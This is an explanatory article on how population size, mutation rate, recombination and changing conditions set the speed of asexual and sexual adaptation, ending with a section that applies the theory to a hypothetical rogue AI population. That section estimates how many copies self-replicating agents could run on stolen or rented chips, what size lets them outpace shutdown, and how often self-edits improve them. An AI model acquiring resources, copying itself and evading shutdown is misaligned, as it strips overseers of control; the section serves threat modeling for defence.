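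With s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, drift dominates in a population of a thousand, which keeps mutations that reduce fitness by up to about 0.05%. This limit is lowest, about 0.03%, in a population of roughly 3,500, where drift and sweeps matter equally. In the wave, the limit is about 0.2%, because T is 495 generations. Passengers that reduce fitness by more than this quickly become rare. In very large populations, Good and Desai's formula predicts that a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% becomes universal at 61% of the rate of a harmless one, and a mutation that reduces it by 1% does so at under 1% of that rate.

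### The band of emergent neutrality

Schiffels and colleagues worked out what interference does to weak mutations of both kinds. They found that mutations with an advantage or cost smaller than

1/(2N) + the number of sweeps per generation

become universal at nearly the same rate as mutations with no effect. They called this emergent neutrality. The first term is the effect of drift and the second the effect of competing lineages. In the exponential example with ten million individuals, a sweep occurs about every 160 generations, so the band extends to about 0.6% on either side of zero. Drift alone would give a band about 120,000 times narrower. Over a quarter of the new beneficial mutations in that population fall inside the band, and selection hardly distinguishes them from harmful ones.

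They simulated populations of 2,000 individuals in a changing environment, where the better variant at each of 1,000 genome sites occasionally became the worse one. About 60% of the mutations that took over were passengers, and a fifth of those were harmful. The formula matched the simulated rates well.

A beneficial mutation of a given strength therefore has the greatest advantage over a neutral one at an intermediate population size. As a small population grows, the mutation becomes more likely to take over than a neutral one, but this advantage fades once sweeps are so frequent that the mutation falls inside the band. Genome sites inside the band hold nearly random variants, so a fast-adapting population can carry many small defects that a slower one would repair. Schiffels and colleagues doubt that this goes far in natural microbes, since a genome full of random sites would hardly function.

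Neher and Shraiman (2011), in *Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations*, found a similar window of near-neutrality even in populations that occasionally exchange genes.

### How much harmful mutations slow adaptation

Harmful mutations also slow adaptation by reducing the fitness of the individuals in which beneficial mutations arise. When beneficial mutations are rare, harmful mutations slow adaptation most if each one reduces fitness by s, the same amount that a beneficial mutation increases it. Mutations that are much more harmful disappear quickly, so few individuals carry them, and mutations that are much less harmful barely hold their carriers back. When the harm equals s, harmful mutations arising at rate U_d per individual per generation reduce the speed of adaptation by a fraction of about U_d/s.

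In the wave, a beneficial mutation takes longer to either fix or die out, so the harmful mutations that slow adaptation most are milder than in the mutation-limited regime. Good and Desai's formulas for very large populations together imply that harmful mutations reduce the speed by a fraction of at most about 0.6·U_d/x_c. This loss is smaller than in the mutation-limited regime because the nose's advantage x_c is larger than s.

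*E. coli* acquires about 0.0025 mutations of all kinds per genome per generation, according to figures that Schiffels and colleagues cite. If all of these mutations were harmful and of the size that slows adaptation most, they would slow it by about 12% in a mutation-limited population with s = 0.02 and by about 3% in a wave of ten million individuals. For the yeast in Frenkel's experiment, Good and Desai calculated that harmful mutations would begin to matter at a harmful mutation rate (U_d) of about 0.01, ten times yeast's total mutation rate.

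Their formulas hold when the slowdown is small. In simulations of ten million individuals, they remained surprisingly accurate even when harmful mutations were far more common than beneficial ones. The formulas do not cover cases where harmful mutations accumulate through drift faster than selection can remove them. In small populations, this accumulation can reverse adaptation.

### What a higher mutation rate buys

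A population can adapt faster by growing or by mutating more. The table shows the factor by which each change raises the speed, ignoring harmful mutations. The first three rows start from U = 10⁻⁶, with s = 0.02 where benefits are equal and a mean s of 0.02 where they are exponentially distributed. The last row starts from U = 0.01 and s = 0.0001.

| Population | Tenfold larger population | Tenfold higher beneficial mutation rate |
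|---|---|---|
| 10³, equal benefits | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 10⁷, equal benefits | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10⁷, exponential benefits | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10⁶, many tiny changes | 1.1 | 4.8 |

With unequal benefits, as with equal ones, a tenfold higher mutation rate only about doubles the speed of adaptation in a large population, and a tenfold larger population increases it even less. When mutations are very frequent and have tiny effects, the speed grows as U^(2/3), where U is the mutation rate, so raising the mutation rate again helps substantially, while enlarging the population barely helps.

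A real increase in the mutation rate also raises the rate of harmful mutations, and population size determines how much these slow adaptation. If *E. coli* mutated ten times as often and all its harmful mutations were of the worst size, U_d would be 0.025, slightly more than s. In a small population, the share of individuals free of harmful mutations would fall from about 88% to 29%, so the tenfold gain in speed would shrink to about threefold. In a wave of ten million, harmful mutations would reduce the speed by at most about a quarter, and the doubling in speed would shrink to about 1.6-fold. Harmful mutations remove a smaller share of the gain in the large population, but the small population still gains more from the increase.

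The simulations in *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2011) are consistent with this. When U_d was below the fitness lost to a harmful mutation, most beneficial mutations that spread through the whole population had arisen in individuals free of harmful ones. Such individuals become scarce once U_d exceeds that loss.

The best mutation rate is therefore finite. *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate* (2010) reports simulations in which beneficial mutations largely determined that optimum, and the exact effects of harmful ones mattered little unless very slightly harmful mutations were common. Its model assumes that harmful mutations have much larger effects on average than beneficial ones, which is true of many organisms but not necessarily all. Good and Desai note that some well-adapted microbes with high mutation rates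 have evolved back toward lower ones. They take this as a hint that harmful mutations become a heavier burden as improvements run out, but they call the idea speculative without better measurements.

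## Exchange between lineages, exhausted improvements and growing populations

The logarithmic curve describes a well-mixed population of constant size, living in constant conditions, whose lineages never exchange mutations or run out of improvements. Few real populations satisfy all five assumptions. Exchanging mutations can make a large population adapt hundreds of times faster, while a shortage of improvements can slow adaptation more than a hundredfold.

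### Exchange between lineages

Ronald Fisher and Muller recognized that mating can bring together beneficial mutations from rival lineages by mixing two parents' genes, a process called recombination. If one parent carries mutation A and the other carries mutation B on a different chromosome, a quarter of their offspring carry both.

Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011), in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*, calculated how much exchange between lineages speeds up adaptation. In their main model, individuals mostly copy themselves but also mate at a rate r per generation. When they mate, two offspring replace two random parents, and each parental gene goes to one offspring or the other at random. A new mutation must keep moving to fitter individuals through mating, because the population's average fitness rises and eventually overtakes every fixed combination of genes.

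The outcome depends on how r compares with the spread of fitness in the population. If mutations change partners faster than selection can sort the combinations, the quality of the first carrier hardly matters, and a new mutation survives with its usual chance of about s. If mating is rarer, only mutations that arise in very fit individuals have much chance. When r is well above 2s·√(NU), the speed of adaptation is

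v ≈ NUs²·(1 − 4NUs²/r²),

which is the linear law with a small correction. When r is well below s·√(NU/ln(NU)), but still much larger than s, it is

v ≈ 2r²·ln(NU) / ln²(r/s).

In the running example of s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, a population of ten million in which half the individuals mate each generation adapts at a rate of 3.7 × 10⁻³. That is 94% of the speed the linear law predicts and about 60 times the speed of an asexual population of the same size. Speed is therefore proportional to N again, until interference returns at an N of about r²/(4Us²), where r is the fraction of individuals that mate each generation. This threshold is 6 million if a tenth of the population mates and 160 million if half does. Without exchange, interference begins at about 100,000 individuals.

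Beyond that point the speed again grows with the logarithm of the mutation supply, but it is now multiplied by r². If a million beneficial mutations arise per generation, doubling the population raises the speed by 5%, whereas doubling the mating rate from 50 to 100 times s nearly triples it. The increase is less than fourfold because r also appears in the logarithm in the denominator.

Neher and colleagues also modeled individuals that pick up one gene at a time, somewhat as bacteria take up DNA from their surroundings. In that model, the speed of adaptation hardly depends on s, because stronger mutations add more to fitness each time they spread but establish less often. In their simulations of the main model, with 20,000 individuals and s = 0.002, the chance that a new mutation survived rose steeply with the mating rate and leveled off at 2s, as in a population without interference. The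 theory matched the simulations better as the mutation supply grew, although its errors shrink only with the logarithm of that supply.

These models let any two genes separate freely, but genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. Weissman and Barton (2012) took this into account in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*. They measure recombination by the map length R, the average number of places per generation at which a genome switches from one parent's copy to the other's. A stretch of genome that averages one such crossover per generation is one Morgan long, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of a Morgan.

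A spreading mutation hinders others that lie within a distance of about s from it, for about 1/s generations. A strong mutation therefore blocks a wide region briefly and a weak one blocks a narrow region for longer. Neher points out that the product of width and duration is roughly the same for both, so the genome has room for a certain number of sweeps whatever their strength. If λ₀ is the number of sweeps per Morgan per generation that would occur without interference, the number that do occur is, by Weissman and Barton's formula,

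λ ≈ λ₀ / (1 + 2λ₀).

In a Wright–Fisher population λ₀ is 2NUs/R, so the speed is proportional to N while λ₀ is far below one half. When λ₀ is large, λ approaches one half, which is one sweep per centimorgan every 200 generations. Recombination then mainly determines the speed, and population size, mutation rate and the strength of selection matter little.

With the same s and U as before and a genome one Morgan long, a sexual population of a million adapts at 93% of the speed it would have without interference, compared with about 10% for an asexual population of the same size. The percentage for sexual populations falls to 56% at ten million and about 1% at a billion. Weissman and Barton found in simulations that the number of sweeps keeps rising past the supposed limit, but very slowly.

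Weissman and Hallatschek (2013), in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes*, explained this slow rise. They treated the genome as a chain of stretches so short that recombination seldom breaks one up while a mutation inside it is spreading. Each stretch evolves as a small asexual population would, with its own traveling wave. For mutations of equal strength, they obtained

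λ ≈ 2·ln(2Ns) / ln[ln(2Ns)·R/U] − 1.

In the example, a population of a billion has about 830 such stretches and completes 1.1 sweeps per generation, while an asexual population of that size completes one every 210 generations. Another tenfold increase in population size raises the rate by 24%, and doubling the map length raises it by about 85%. Because the stretches are mostly independent, a mutation no longer needs to arise in an exceptionally fit individual to succeed. When mutations varied in strength, the ones that took over in most simulations were strong mutations that had arisen in individuals of average fitness.

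Exchange does not speed up adaptation in a population that is already mutation-limited. *Rate of adaptation in sexuals and asexuals* (2013) shows that, in its model, sexual populations adapt faster if the asexual speed rises less than in proportion to the mutation rate. Exchange can also do harm, because it breaks up combinations of mutations as well as creating them. If mutations from different lineages work badly together, crosses between fit individuals produce unfit offspring. Neher describes how a population can then collapse into a few fit clones that gain little from mating.

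In the bacterial experiment described earlier, Cooper found that gene exchange helped most where beneficial mutations were common enough to compete, as predicted. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes a second benefit in yeast populations, where exchange let selection separate out and remove clearly harmful mutations that otherwise spread alongside beneficial ones.

### Improvements that shrink or run out

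In the wave theory, every beneficial mutation has the same advantage, however many the lineage already carries. In practice a mutation usually helps a fit organism less than an unfit one, a pattern biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. *Evolution of resistance under alternative models of selective interference* lists fourteen studies of bacteria, fungi and viruses in which the benefits of mutations declined as a population adapted to constant conditions.

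Lenski's long-term experiment provides the longest record. Each day the researchers move 1% of each bacterial population into fresh medium, where it multiplies a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data. In both, w is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their ancestor when the two compete, and t is time in generations. The hyperbolic curve,

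w = 1 + 0.7007·t / (t + 4431),

levels off at 1.70. The power law,

w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095,

slows down without ever reaching a ceiling. It fitted much better, and when the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately while the hyperbolic curve fell short.

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the curves on 10,000 further generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions between samples from nine of the populations and a strain taken from the experiment at generation 40,000. Because this strain was well adapted, the fitness differences were small enough for the competitions to run for three days, which made the measurements more precise.

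| Generations | Hyperbolic prediction | Power-law prediction | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The bacteria gained significantly more fitness than the hyperbolic curve predicts and slightly more than the power law predicts, though the second difference is barely significant. Even so, adaptation had slowed greatly. The fitted power law rises about 150 times faster at the start than at generation 50,000, and *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that nearly two thirds of the total gain came in the first 5,000 generations.

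Wiser and his colleagues showed that interference combined with diminishing returns produces a power law. A short calculation shows why, and also what happens to the effect of population size. Suppose the advantage of a new mutation falls as fitness rises, in proportion to 1/w^k. In both regimes the speed is roughly s² times a factor C that contains N and U, so the logarithm of w rises at a rate C·s₀²/w^(2k), where s₀ is the advantage at the start. The solution is

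w = (1 + 2k·C·s₀²·t)^(1/(2k)).

An exponent of 0.095 means k is about 5.3, so once a population is 10% fitter than its ancestor, a mutation helps it about 40% less than it would have helped the ancestor.

After the first few thousand generations, the 1 inside the brackets is negligible, and the logarithm of w rises at a rate of 1/(2kt), which does not depend on C. Large and small populations of the same age therefore adapt equally fast, because the larger one has already used up the gains that would have kept it faster. The larger one is fitter, but not by much. If C is ten times as large, as in a mutation-limited population ten times the size, fitness at any later date is 24% higher. If a population that already has a traveling wave grows from ten million to a billion, the difference is about 5%.

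Some of the slowdown may come from the experiment's design. Fitter bacteria exhaust the day's glucose sooner, which shortens the time in which a further improvement can help, as *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018) shows. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015) obtains a power law even when every mutation adds the same amount to the reproduction rate within the day. That power law corresponds to k = 1 and an exponent of one half, but the measured curve is much flatter, so the daily routine can explain only part of the slowdown.

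Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, found the same pattern in fission yeast, where strains that started out less fit caught up with fitter ones. A power-law model also predicted published results from several other species. The mechanism is less consistent than the pattern. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports that adaptation slowed in both environments tested, but the average effect of a mutation became worse in only one.

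Beneficial mutations can also become rarer, which lowers U. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) kept populations of a bacteria-infecting virus so small that drift overwhelmed selection and fitness fell. The decline stopped at a plateau, and the most important reason was that beneficial mutations became far more common as fitness dropped. By the same logic, a well-adapted population should have few improvements left.

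A fall in U can return a large population to the mutation-limited regime, which Park and colleagues define by NU·ln(N) being well below 1. In a population of ten million with s = 0.02, a drop in U from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ cuts the speed of adaptation to about a sixteenth. After the drop, a tenfold larger population adapts 4.6 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times before. Lenski's populations are further from the boundary of this regime, and U would have to fall roughly 2,000-fold for them to reach it.

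A fall in s alone hardly changes the overlap between sweeps. The overlap ends only if the benefits become so small that drift outweighs them. Those mutations then no longer count as beneficial, so U has fallen too.

### Growing populations

The theory holds N constant, but a population that has just reached a new habitat may grow exponentially for many generations. If it grows at rate G, the mutation supply also grows at rate G. More of the new mutants survive as well, because almost every lineage is expanding. With G = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the survival chance of a beneficial mutant in Desai and Fisher's model rises from 2% to 11%. But an individual without the mutation has a 9% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so selection has little effect on which lineages survive.

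Sweeps don't speed up as a population grows. Carriers of a mutation still increase at rate s relative to the rest of the population, and a mutation that arises later starts from a smaller share. Suppose a population grows from ten individuals to a billion at G = 0.1, with U = 10⁻⁶. This takes 184 generations. After 92 generations the population passes 100,000, the size at which interference would begin if growth stopped. The first beneficial lineage likely to last appears at a size of about a million, and by the end of the expansion carriers typically make up only about 0.02% of the population, so average fitness has barely changed.

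A population that expands this fast therefore enters the interference regime before it completes a single sweep. It adapts slowly during the expansion and ends it with many small competing lineages, which start the slow early phase of a wave. It reaches the speed that the curve gives for a billion individuals only much later.

Slow growth is simpler because the population has time to settle at each size, so it moves along the ordinary curve. At G = 0.0001, a tenfold increase takes 23,000 generations, far longer than a sweep. In the interference regime, the logarithm of N then rises steadily with time, and so does the speed.

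*Traveling waves of selective sweeps* (2009) is a mathematical study motivated by growing masses of cells. Its main theorem covers an exponentially growing population in which new mutations arise before older ones have taken over. The problem is solvable because only the newest mutation is rare enough for chance to matter, and deterministic equations describe the spread of the older ones.

### Populations divided in space

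In a well-mixed population, a mutant competes with everyone at once. On a surface, such as a bacterial colony on a plate, it competes only with its neighbors, and its descendants can expand only at the edge of their patch. The edge advances at a speed proportional to s, so a sweep through a population spread over d dimensions takes about N^(1/d)/s generations, according to Krug. For a million individuals on a plane with s = 0.02, that is 50,000 generations, a hundred times as long as in a well-mixed population.

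Weissman and Barton note that dividing a population across space does not change the probability that a mutation takes over, provided the mutation has the same advantage everywhere and nothing interferes with it. The speed of adaptation therefore still rises in proportion to population size while beneficial mutations are rare. But each sweep takes longer in a divided population, so interference begins at a smaller population size.

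Beyond that size the speed stops rising altogether. After t generations a patch of mutants has spread a distance of about st and contains about (st)^d individuals. New mutations establish inside it at a rate of Us per individual, so the first is likely to appear when U·(st)^(d+1) is about 1, that is, after 1/(s·U^(1/(d+1))) generations. Dividing s by this time gives the limit that Krug reports:

v ≈ s²·U^(1/(d+1)).

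The limit does not depend on N, because the size of the rest of the population does not affect the patch that produces the next mutation. The next table gives the limit for s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, along with the population size at which the linear law reaches it. Both values are rough because the formula omits constant factors.

| Arrangement | Highest speed | Population size at which the speed levels off |
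|---|---|---|
| Line (d = 1) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 |
| Surface (d = 2) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |
| Volume (d = 3) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |

A well-mixed population of a billion adapts at a rate of 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 24 times as fast as a population of any size on a surface. Krug adds that harmful mutations are more dangerous in spatially spread populations. If these mutations arise often enough, fitness declines steadily even in very large ones.

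Separate sites with rare movement between them have a similar effect. Suppose there are a hundred sites of 10,000 individuals each, and each site sends one individual to another site every hundred generations. A migrant carrying a beneficial mutation with s = 0.02 has a one in fifty chance of establishing, so a site that the mutation has taken over passes it on about once every 5,000 generations. The mutation then needs about 23,000 generations to reach half the sites, compared with about 500 to reach half of a well-mixed population of a million. In that time, about 460 other beneficial mutations establish somewhere, compared with ten in the well-mixed population. If each site sent out a migrant every generation, it would pass the mutation on every 50 generations, and the population would behave almost as if it were well mixed.

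### Changing conditions

A population in an unchanging environment eventually uses up the easy improvements. When conditions change, some variants that were neutral or harmful become beneficial, and U rises again. The further the population lags behind the new conditions, the more it can gain by adapting.

A simple model shows how this changes the effect of population size. Suppose a genome has 1,000 sites, each with a better and a worse variant, and every 10,000 generations the better variant changes at one of them. Each site mutates once in a billion births, and the better variant gives a fitness advantage of s = 0.02. A population of 100,000 accumulates outdated sites until it corrects them as fast as new ones appear, which happens when about 50 are outdated. A population of a million reaches this balance at about five. Both populations then gain one mutation every 10,000 generations,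 because the environment determines the pace, but the larger one is ten times closer to the best attainable fitness.

Hosts and their pathogens provide a well-studied case of a target that moves in response to the population itself. A new virus variant spreads because few people are immune to it, and as it spreads more of them become immune. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* (2024) describes this with two equations. If x is the variant's share of infections and s its current advantage,

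dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x) and ds/dt = −ν·x·s,

where ν measures how quickly immunity erodes the advantage. Dividing one equation by the other and solving gives the variant's final share,

x = 1 − e^(−s₀/ν),

where s₀ is its initial advantage. A variant with s₀ = 0.03 reaches 95% if ν is 0.01, but only 26% if ν is 0.1. Its advantage then disappears before it has replaced its competitors, and the sweep remains partial. Interference is strong when new variants arrive at a higher rate than their typical initial advantage. Such a population can keep adapting indefinitely, and Neher notes that influenza acquires several adaptive mutations a year, mainly in response to its hosts' immune systems.

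Organisms can also change conditions for one another, even in a laboratory flask that nobody alters. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested five mutations that often succeeded early in Lenski's experiment, singly and in pairs, and found that their benefits depended on how common their carriers were. *Adaptation, clonal interference, and frequency-dependent interactions in a long-term evolution experiment* (2015) reports that such an interaction let two lineages coexist for more than 6,000 generations in one of Lenski's populations. The coexistence ended when one lineage had accumulated enough further beneficial mutations to drive the other extinct.

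## Size, mutation rate and generation time of a rogue AI population

As of October 2026, nobody had observed a rogue AI population that sustains itself. Estimates of its size, mutation rate and generation time therefore have to come from indirect evidence, such as what a copy costs to run, how long it takes to make and how often AI agents improve their own code.

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model of rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on the 2025 test suite RepliBench, models of that time had many of the necessary skills but could not reliably deploy working copies of themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) showed that several models could complete the whole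 process against deliberately weak laboratory targets, and that some of the copies could copy themselves in turn. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) offers a theory of how a population of such copies could take off, presented as a prediction of something not yet observed.

### What counts as one individual

A bacterium is an individual because it copies itself and passes its mutations to its descendants. For an AI system, the individual could be at least three things: a running agent, which is one instance of a model working on its own task; a copy of the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, which can serve many agents at once; or a team of agents under one scaffold, the ordinary program code that calls the model, gives it tools and stores its notes.

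Suppose a rogue population has 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each copy of the weights needs two chips, and each copy serves thirty agents at a time.

| What counts as one individual | N |
|---|---|
| A running agent | 15,000 |
| A copy of the weights | 500 |
| A team of 100 agents | 150 |
| Everything under a single controller | 1 |

Crawley and Tanaka count active systems that can help add more systems. A controller and its subagents are one unit if they act as one system, and a weight file that nothing runs does not count. The theory of adaptation also requires that an individual can carry a heritable change that its competitors lack. Agents that each keep their own instructions and pass them to their copies are separate individuals, but fifty agents that read their instructions from the same file are one individual, because an edit to that file changes all fifty at once.

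The last row of the table is therefore a real possibility. If one controller sends every edit to every machine, no lineages compete, and the population improves the way a company updates its software. A population can have a different N for each kind of change. Thousands of agents that share one model have N = 1 for changes to the weights and N in the thousands for changes to their private notes.

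A population attempts the same number of edits whether we count agents or copies of the weights as individuals. If 500 copies run 15,000 agents and each agent attempts one edit a week, the total is 15,000 attempts a week, or thirty per copy. Counting copies instead of agents lowers N and raises U by the same factor, so the mutation supply, NU, stays the same. Once lineages interfere, the speed of adaptation depends on N and U separately, and the choice of unit matters.

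### How many copies a population could run

Air and colleagues give prices for the hardware they used. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. A 122-billion-parameter model needs two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so a monthly budget buys the following numbers of continuously running copies.

| Monthly budget | Smaller model | Larger model |
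|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 to 14 | about 2 |
| $1 million | 700 to 1,400 | 170 to 270 |
| $100 million | 70,000 to 140,000 | 17,000 to 27,000 |

A population running on stolen computers would not have to rent hardware, but its size would depend on how many suitable machines it could reach. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with the right chips, since only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such chips.

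The world's stock of AI chips limits how large a rogue population could grow. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power for AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably held fewer than 4 million of these at the end of 2025, so much of the stock lies outside the leading laboratories. A rogue population with 0.01% of the stock would have 1,500 chips, enough to run 750 copies of the larger model. With 1%, it would have 150,000 chips and could run 75,000 copies.

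The number of running agents is higher, because each copy of a model can serve several. Epoch AI separately estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents it used to serve its models. That hardware can perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. Generating one token, the fragment of text a model writes in one step, takes 100 to 600 billion operations with GPT-5, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from ChatGPT's message traffic gives about 20 trillion, and the combined median is 19 trillion.

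The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens equal a person's working day. At the speed of human thought, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. In METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. That is about 15 workers per chip, in line with the thirty agents per pair of chips assumed above, but the range is from about one to several hundred per chip.

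At 15 agents per chip, 1% of the world's stock of chips would run about 2 million agents. The largest fleet that Crawley and Tanaka cite is the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI started and authorized those agents, so they show that this many can run at once, but not that a rogue population could reach that size.

### Whether a population of a given size would last

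The theory of adaptation takes N as given, but a rogue population has to replace the copies it loses. Crawley and Tanaka describe this with four quantities. In each interval, the population loses a share μ of its members. The members also make one joint attempt to add more, which succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κ new units per member. The growth rate per interval is

κ·p(N) − μ.

They treat the attempt as a search. Each further level of depth multiplies the work by a constant factor and solves a constant share of the cases that remain. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of the work done, and they assume that the work is proportional to the number of agents. If a population of N₀ succeeds with probability p₀, then

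p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)·(N/N₀)^(−β),

where β measures how much agents gain from collaborating. Setting growth to zero gives the critical size

N_crit = N₀·[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

A population below a critical size shrinks and one above it grows, even if their members are equally capable. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and the failure rate falls in proportion to N^−β, where N is the population size and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463.

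That figure only illustrates the mechanism, and it is very sensitive to β. Halving β raises the critical size to about 13,400, and doubling it lowers the size to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka point to studies of software tasks in which success rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. For cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's published data stop at 16 agents, and none of these studies measured success at adding new members. The model also assumes that large and small populations lose the same share of their members, which would be false if larger populations were easier to detect.

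The critical size is an unstable balance, because a population pushed above or below it keeps moving in that direction. If the model is right, a population can hold a constant size only where something else stops its growth, most plausibly a shortage of machines. A small population, such as one of a hundred, is then either dying out, still growing on its own abilities with little need for collaboration, or already filling the few places it can reach.

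Defenders could also reduce the effective population size without reducing the usual number of copies. If they cut a population of 10,000 copies to 100 every tenth generation and it recovered immediately each time, its effective size would be about 920.

### Exact copies and deliberate edits

Microbes mutate because they copy their DNA imperfectly. A computer copies a file exactly, so a model that reproduces only by copying its weight file cannot evolve, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The mutation rate U in such a population is zero, whatever the population size N.

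Random errors would not supply much useful variation either. Hintze evolved populations of 100 tiny language models that copied their own weights and changed a few of them at random. Each model also carried the controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Average accuracy among working models rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the broken copies.

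Twelve populations at that rate each survived because a mutation disabled the line of code that made further mutations. Programs with this mutation produced no broken offspring, took over, and stopped evolving. Selection for reliable copying could also push U to zero in a rogue AI population, since a program, unlike an organism, can copy itself perfectly.

Heritable variation would then have to come from deliberate edits to an agent's prompts, scaffold or weights. The best evidence concerns scaffolds. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) let coding agents rewrite their own scaffold while the weights stayed fixed. A 35-billion-parameter model's score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the evolved scaffold. A lineage could therefore keep improvements to its scaffold after replacing its weights, which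 has no close parallel in biology.

Only edits that carry over into later runs count as mutations in the theory's sense. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats this adoption as the defining step, so an agent that has only rewritten candidate code, even many times, has not yet passed anything on.

### How often an edit helps

The most informative measurements come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, lets them rewrite their own code, and tests the results. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzes its public logs. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, 36% to 40% of ordinary attempts produced a working agent that did well enough in a first test to be tested on at least 50 tasks. In the main run, these agents' scores differed from their parents' by 1.1 percentage points on average, with a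 standard deviation of 7.2 points. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6.

Part of that spread is measurement noise, because He had only one evaluation per agent. He puts the noise at about 3.3 points or less, which leaves a real spread of about 6.4. He also simulated the run assuming that edits have no effect on average. Selection among them still raised the best score to a median of 51%, close to the 50% the real system reached. If the effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, half of the working edits help and 22% help by at least 5 points. Counting failed attempts, U would be about 0.2 per attempt for any gain and about 0.09 for a gain of at least 5 points. These figures are rough, because the agents that reached the longer test had already passed a selection step.

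A different experiment gave a much lower rate. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run about 700 experiments in two days to speed up the training of a small language model. Twenty of them, about 3%, helped. The agent edited a training program, not itself, so this measures how often an agent finds an improvement in code, not how often it improves its own ability to spread.

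Hintze gives figures for unplanned variation in tiny models that reproduced by training their offspring on a text describing how to build them. Errors in copying this text acted as mutations. When the ancestor copied itself well, all 17 mutations among 60 offspring over three generations were lethal. When the ancestor was deliberately made a poor replicator, two beneficial mutations arose within the first three generations in a population of 100 and took over, so at least two of about 300 births carried a beneficial mutation.

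| Source of change | Attempts | Share that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents editing their own code (He) | archive of one long run | about 20% for any gain, about 9% for 5 points or more |
| Agent editing a training program (Fortune) | about 700 | 3% |
| Copying errors, poor replicator (Hintze) | about 300 | at least 0.7% |
| Copying errors, replicator that already copied well (Hintze) | 60 | none |

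Even the lowest nonzero rate is at least 70 times the highest estimate for bacteria, which is one in ten thousand. But these are rates per attempt or per error-prone birth, while U is a rate per individual per generation. U also depends on how often a rogue agent would try to change itself, which nobody has measured. An agent has reason to be cautious, since more than half of the attempts in He's data did not produce an agent that passed the first test. It can limit the risk by keeping a backup and testing each edit, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but testing uses computing time that the agent could spend on copying itself. Detecting small gains takes a lot of testing. With noise of 3.3 points, an agent would have to repeat the whole comparison about eleven times to reduce the error to one point.

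The theory also assumes that mutations are blind, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to arise because it would be useful. Agents could in principle find useful changes more often than this, as a model by Liu and colleagues shows. In the model, an agent has L components, d of which are faulty, and it solves a task only if all k components required for that task work. An editor that picks any component at random finds a faulty one with probability d/L, which shrinks as the agent improves. An editor that picks at random from the k components required for a failed task finds a faulty one with probability at least 1/k, because at least one of them must be faulty. With L = 1,000, d = 10 and k = 5, that is at least 20% instead of 1%. U would then stay high in a well-adapted agent, whereas in microbes it falls.

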